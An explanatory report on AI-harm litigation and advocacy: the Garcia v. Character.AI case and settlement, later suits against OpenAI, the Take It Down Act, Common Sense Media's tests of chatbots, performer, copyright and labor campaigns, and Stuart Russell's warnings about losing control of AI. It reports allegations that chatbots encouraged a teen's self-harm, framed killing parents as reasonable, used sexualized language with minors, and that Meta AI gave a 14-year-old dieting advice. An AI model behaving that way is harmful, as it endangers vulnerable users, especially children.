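A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must accept the complaint's factual allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or whether Google had built any of it. The ruling allowed Garcia to demand documents and question witnesses, but she would have had to prove her allegations later.

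In a September 2025 filing against Shazeer, Garcia's lawyers argued that causation was a question for whoever decided the facts at trial, and that the evidence was still incomplete. They also said that a message Sewell sent minutes before his death strongly supported their case. No jury weighed the other explanations the defense could have offered, including the conditions his therapist had diagnosed, or Garcia's possible reply that the app had caused or worsened those conditions.

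No higher court reviewed the ruling before the settlement. The companies, with FIRE's support, asked to appeal immediately, but Conway refused in July 2025. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) gives two reasons for the refusal: the case would continue even if the appeal succeeded, and the appeals court would have to examine the factual allegations as well as the law.

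### What Garcia asked of the Senate

Garcia, who is a lawyer, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. She asked Congress to:

- protect state product liability and consumer protection law
- prohibit companies from letting chatbots engage children with romantic or sensual output
- require age checks, safety testing and procedures for users in crisis
- guarantee parents access to their children's data
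- make clear that the First Amendment is no defense for exploiting children through AI
- keep investigating the industry's business practices

Her first request is relevant to the dispute over federal preemption because her suit relied on Florida law. Her request about data came from her own experience. Garcia told the senators that she had not been allowed to see her son's final messages because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets.

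She has continued to argue that companies' voluntary measures are inadequate. After Character.AI announced new limits for minors that October, she said its plan to verify ages was "meaningless without transparency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. She saw this as a reason to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and the GUARD Act, the chatbot bill that Murphy co-sponsored. A committee later approved the GUARD Act unanimously, Fox News reported.

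### Character.AI's limits for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these chats to two hours a day and then reduce the time further. The Australian online-safety regulator eSafety confirms that the ban took effect on 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

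The timing only partly supports crediting Garcia's suit for the ban. The ban came a year after she sued and five months after Conway's ruling, but only six weeks after the Senate hearing and in the same week that senators introduced the GUARD Act. Two days after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley had demanded internal communications from Character.AI and four other companies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children.

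Character.AI attributed the change to news reports and questions from regulators, K-12 Dive reported. But a company has good reason not to credit the people suing it, so its explanation doesn't rule out the lawsuit's influence. Garcia had also added to the political pressure by testifying at the hearing. Her suit probably helped bring about the ban, but there is no good way to tell whether the company would have acted without it.

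The protections announced on the day Garcia sued are easier to connect with the case, although they still let teenagers chat with the characters. The complaint says the app stopped being rated as suitable for 12-year-olds in August 2024, two months before she sued, so that change cannot have been a response to the filing.

Garcia called the ban "too late" in NBC News' *Mom who sued Character.AI over son's suicide*. Lawyers for the families also worried about how a sudden cutoff would affect children who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots.

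### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms are secret. Nolan (2026) noted in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case.

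Character.AI and the plaintiffs' law firm issued a joint statement promising to keep working on youth safety. By July, Character.AI was describing the agreement as a "comprehensive settlement of all claims" by families over alleged injuries to minors.

A secret settlement is poor evidence of who would have won. Companies may pay because they expect to lose, or because a trial would be expensive, embarrassing or likely to set a bad precedent. The courts never decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death or whether Google shared responsibility, and no appeals court ruled on the speech question. Later plaintiffs can cite Conway's order as an example, but other judges do not have to follow it.

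### The suits that followed

In another Character.AI case, from Texas, Mandi Furniss alleged that the app's chatbots had used sexualized language with her autistic son and drastically changed his behavior, according to Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025). Nolan reports an allegation that a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and presented murdering his parents as a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

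Later suits were filed against OpenAI. The best known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI has expressed sympathy but denies liability for his death. In August 2026 it released ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts conversations about suicide, self-harm and romance, according to TIME's *Meetali Jain* (2026).

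Jain, the founder of Tech Justice Law, represented Garcia and joined TIME's list a year after her. She believes other lawyers had turned down the Garcia case because they expected a judge to dismiss it. Conway's ruling showed that at least one judge would let such a case proceed. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), Jain estimates that about 250 people contacted her organization between May 2024 and July 2026 about harms they attributed to chatbots. About 80% of them were men.

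In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with other state suits against OpenAI so that they could share evidence and legal rulings. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion covering eight of them. Five of the eight are over deaths, and only two involve minors. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself.

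State governments have since sued too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that their main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state suing over misleading claims usually does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which would have been among the hardest parts of Garcia's case.

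The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one investigation than to eight. Bernard and Hendrix also point out that the complaints closely resemble the states' earlier claims against Meta, which led to a settlement that August. That precedent may have influenced the attorneys general more than Garcia's case did.

None of these chatbot suits appears to have reached a verdict or an appellate ruling by early December 2026, and *Raine* does not appear to have a trial date.

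### What the filings show about harm

Court filings can be good evidence about individual cases because they may contain a user's messages, a company's internal warnings and sworn testimony, though a complaint presents those materials in the way most favorable to the plaintiff. Together, the chatbot suits make it hard to deny that troubling conversations happen.

Lawsuits cannot show how common harm is. People sue when something terrible has happened, they blame a chatbot for it, and a lawyer will take the case. Others may have been harmed without linking the harm to a chatbot, and people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. The same problem applies to Jain's 250 contacts, and the large share of men among them may partly reflect who seeks legal help.

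OpenAI's own figures cover far more people but don't measure harm. In October 2025, the company disclosed that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 0.15%, discussed suicide with the chatbot each week. Many may already have been suicidal, and the figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. Estimating a rate of harm would require following users and similar non-users over time.

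## What the campaigners, unions and researchers won

Elliston Berry asked for a new federal law instead of suing. She and her mother, Anna McAdams, got one 13 months after Senator Ted Cruz's office first responded to them. No other campaigner among the Shapers has such a clear result.

### Elliston Berry and the Take It Down Act

On 2 October 2023 Berry, then 14, woke up in Aledo, Texas, to frantic texts from a friend. Someone had used AI to alter ordinary social media photos of her and two friends to make them appear nude. Within a day, fakes of nine girls were going around her high school, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). TIME reports that the school and the police failed to act. Cruz and McAdams say the Snapchat accounts targeting Berry stayed up until her family went to Cruz.

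Cruz, who introduced the bill and should know where the idea came from, called Berry "the impetus" for it. That supports TIME's decision to credit her, even though politicians like to put a sympathetic person in front of a bill. Berry had help from the families of two high school students, who called for federal action at a hearing in June 2024, and from First Lady Melania Trump, who later campaigned for the law.

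The criminal part of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) took effect when President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. It covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries", which are fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real image. Many states already had laws against sharing real images without consent, but many of those laws did not address AI fakes. For a forgery, the rules depend on the age of the person shown:

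| | Adult | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or intent | The publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it | The publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify sexual desire |
| Other conditions | The person did not consent, had not willingly exposed what is shown in public or commercially, and the content is not a matter of public concern | None of these |
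| Longest sentence for publishing | 2 years | 3 years |
| Longest sentence for threatening to publish | 18 months | 30 months |

The law makes it an offence to publish a forgery or threaten to. Making one and keeping it private does not break this law, although laws on child sexual abuse material may apply if the person shown is a minor.

The second part gave websites and apps that host users' content until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request the removal of an image. A request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement that the person shown did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these requirements, and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the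 civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

### Enforcement so far

ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the FTC started by writing to large platforms, including Meta, TikTok and X, the week before the deadline to remind them of their duties. The day after the deadline, it announced warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them that the letters were not formal findings that they had broken the law. By September it was publishing advice on how to report a platform that had missed the 48-hour limit.

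The removal duty does little about the tools themselves. In its letters, the FTC faulted the 12 companies for giving victims no way to request removal, so a nudify service could fix that violation by adding a form. The newsletter Indicator objected before the law passed that the bill did not target the core problem.

Prosecutors have achieved more. A Court Watch report, summarized in Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), describes three successful prosecutions over manipulated images, all against people who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the law would work as well against isolated abuse by ex-boyfriends, classmates or strangers, which is the kind Berry experienced.

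In September 2026 a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years, the first sentence under the Act, according to *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026). His crimes also involved real images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act allows at most three years for a single offence, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone who posts one fake would face.

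### The risk of wrongful takedowns

The legal scholar Jess Miers agrees that these images do serious harm, but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025). The law's text gives some support to this worry. Platforms risk a large penalty if they ignore a valid request, but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful image in good faith. The removal rules also lack the criminal section's exception for matters of public concern, and they give the person who posted an image no right to contest its removal. A platform with millions of users may therefore find it cheapest to delete whatever anyone reports.

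Supporters can reply that the signature and the statement about consent should deter some false requests, and that a platform only has to comply "reasonably". Speed also matters to victims. The fakes in Aledo reached nine girls within a day, so even a 48-hour limit would have been too slow to stop their spread.

Miers is probably right about the incentives, but how much lawful material platforms will remove is harder to predict. The Act does not require them to publish how many requests they receive or grant.

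WBUR (2026) reported that Berry had since joined the security company Adaptive Security and a consulting group to offer parents and educators free training on preventing deepfake abuse.

### Common Sense Media's chatbot tests

Bruce Reed, a former adviser to President Biden, heads AI work at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Its testers pose as teenagers to find chatbot failures before they lead to lawsuits like Garcia's.

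Torney (2025) described the method in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, at the Senate hearing where Garcia also testified. Working with a mental health lab at Stanford Medicine, the testers used accounts modeled on teenagers' to talk to leading chatbots about self-harm, eating disorders, sex and other risky subjects. They found some of the worst failures in Meta AI, which is built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Only about one in five conversations in which a tester's messages clearly concerned suicide or self-harm led to an appropriate crisis response. In another test, a tester using an account registered to a 14-year-old described extreme dieting and asked for weight-loss influencers to follow, and Meta AI supplied a list.

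Meta said it had fixed the problems. Torney answered that testers were still getting harmful replies four days before the hearing.

The testers were trying to make the chatbots fail, so their results do not measure how often real teenagers have such conversations. The one-in-five figure is still damaging, because a crisis response should work when a user states the danger openly.

Torney also cited a national poll in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, and over half used them regularly. His definition of a companion includes general chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them for emotional support, so the 72% figure does not measure the share of teenagers on apps like Character.AI.

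### Chatbot laws for minors

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

Common Sense Media withdrew its support for SB 243 after late amendments and backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have allowed minors to use companion chatbots only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, arguing that it might in effect ban minors from using such tools. He had a point, since a determined tester can get almost any chatbot to say something harmful. Supporters could answer that children should not have access to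 products that fail as often as Meta AI did in the tests.

The federal GUARD Act, which has cleared a Senate committee, would go further by banning AI companions for minors and requiring companies to verify users' ages. Adults may also have to hand over identification to use a chatbot, but without age checks the ban would depend on children giving their real ages.

Common Sense Media also proposed a California ballot measure on the issue in October 2025, and OpenAI responded with a rival one. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals into one measure with age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits. OpenAI can be criticized for helping to write rules it would have to follow, but it could have paid for a campaign against a measure it disliked, and it accepted independent audits, which California's law on frontier developers does not require.

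Reed's personal contribution is hard to judge, because Torney presented the test results and Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, was the public face of the ballot campaign.

### Performers and their digital replicas

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, had leverage that Berry and Reed lacked, because his members could strike. In July 2024 he led 2,600 video-game performers on strike for protection from digital replicas, which are AI-generated copies of a performer's voice, likeness or movements.

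The strike lasted almost a year, and members ratified a new contract in July 2025. Companies that want to use a performer's replica must now tell the performer, get their consent and pay them. Performers can also suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies can't use their replicas to make new material. According to TIME, the union has also won better AI terms from movie producers, major record labels and advertisers.

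These terms work best when a replica copies a particular person, and are less useful against a synthetic performer that resembles nobody but takes a job an actor might have had. The problem became public in September 2025, when the creator of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", said talent agents were interested in the character. SAG-AFTRA condemned the project and said that producers bound by its contracts must give notice and bargain before using synthetic performers. Studios that have not signed those contracts have no such obligation to the union.

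### Ed Newton-Rex and copyright

Ed Newton-Rex wants AI companies to get permission before they train models on creative work. He resigned from the AI company Stability AI over the issue and founded Fairly Trained, which certifies companies that use licensed data. It had certified around 20 by August 2025, all of them small developers. These companies show that some kinds of AI product can be built with permission, but not that this would work for the largest models, which need far more data. Newton-Rex can fairly reply that companies aren't entitled to use work without permission just because licensing it is expensive.

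More than 50,000 people signed his open letter against unlicensed AI training. He also organized a silent album by musicians protesting British plans to loosen copyright law.

The British government at first favored letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. Critics said this would leave individual artists to police thousands of companies. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Newton-Rex's side had stopped the plan for the time being, but had not won a rule requiring AI companies to license the work. His share of the credit is uncertain, since famous musicians, publishers and members of the House of Lords also fought the plan.

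In the United States the dispute is mostly about fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on training, though on different grounds. Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta, stressed that the authors suing it had argued their case badly and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Like Conway's order, neither ruling binds other judges.

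### Randi Weingarten's teacher training

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, chose to work with the AI companies. In July 2025 she announced a training program with $23 million in funding from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Teachers attend workshops on using AI for tasks such as drafting lesson plans and thinking up student projects. The program is starting with a campus in New York City. The goal is to train 400,000 educators, about one in ten US teachers, by 2030.

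The union risks becoming dependent on the companies that fund its training. A company that pays to train teachers may gain customers for its products, and a union that relies on that money may find it harder to tell members when those products are unhelpful. The union's best answer is that teachers will encounter these tools anyway, so it is better for the union to run the training than to leave it to the companies. That answer would be more convincing if the workshops also taught teachers when not to use AI.

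The budget is also small, at under $60 per teacher. That would not buy much hands-on instruction, so the program will need either more money or something cheaper than workshops. If the extra money comes from the same companies, the dependence on them will grow.

### What 16 data workers can show

Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist, studies the people who label the data used to train AI. Many of them earn only dollars or pennies an hour, according to TIME's online profile, quoted in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Milagros Miceli among TIME’s 100 Most Influential People in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In her project, the Data Workers' Inquiry, the workers research their own conditions instead of answering an academic's questions. The first group had 16 members, in countries including Kenya, Syria, Brazil and Germany. DAIR's *Milagros Miceli* lists their output as reports,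 documentaries, podcasts and zines (small self-published magazines).

The project can reveal practices that an outsider would not know to ask about, but sixteen people cannot establish how common any condition is. One data-labeling company, Surge AI, worked with about a million contractors in 2025, and workers who volunteer to investigate their jobs may have more complaints than most. If workers in several countries independently describe the same problem, researchers have a good reason to look for it in a larger survey.

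The effect on policy is less clear. Miceli's speaker biography for the 2026 re:publica conference credits her work with informing policy in Europe and Latin America, but it does not name a law or a decision.

### Stuart Russell's condition for release

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's most widely used textbook, makes the most far-reaching demand of this group. He told TIME that governments should not let companies release their systems if they cannot meet rules that reduce the risk to "an acceptable level". Since 2013 he has warned that building machines more intelligent than people, without a reliable way to control them, could destroy civilization.

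Russell doesn't think such machines are certain to arrive soon. In August 2025 he put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can be built with the present approach at 30%. He also saw a 50% chance that it would come too slowly to satisfy investors, which would stall progress. AI has advanced quickly since then, but his argument doesn't depend on AGI being likely. He reasons that even a modest probability is unacceptable if everyone could die. He compares this to putting the whole human race on an untested airplane that can never land.

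Russell co-founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) to give people with such worries a collective voice. Its first conference, in Paris in February 2025, drew more than 700 people in person and another 1,400 online. It brought together researchers who worry about losing control of AI and others who focus on bias, misinformation and jobs. Russell considers that division artificial, since both groups want to keep AI from hurting people. A conference can help them cooperate, but it can't control what companies release.

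He was still pressing governments in February 2026, when he told the news agency AFP at the New Delhi summit that they were failing in their duty by letting private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

The main weakness of his proposal is that nobody has an agreed way to calculate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. A strict limit might therefore block harmless systems, while a vague one would leave the decision to whoever runs the tests. The senators who discussed a power to block unsafe models in 2026 got stuck on much the same problem. Russell replies that companies should have to show their products are safe, and that a company unable to estimate the risk has not done so.

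Russell accepts that regulation would mean solving hard technical and enforcement problems, and cites the repair of the ozone layer and the prohibition of human cloning as precedents. Both are encouraging, but in those cases governments could identify the chemicals and procedures they wanted to stop. In 2025, he thought governments were unlikely to pass meaningful regulation unless a major disaster came first.
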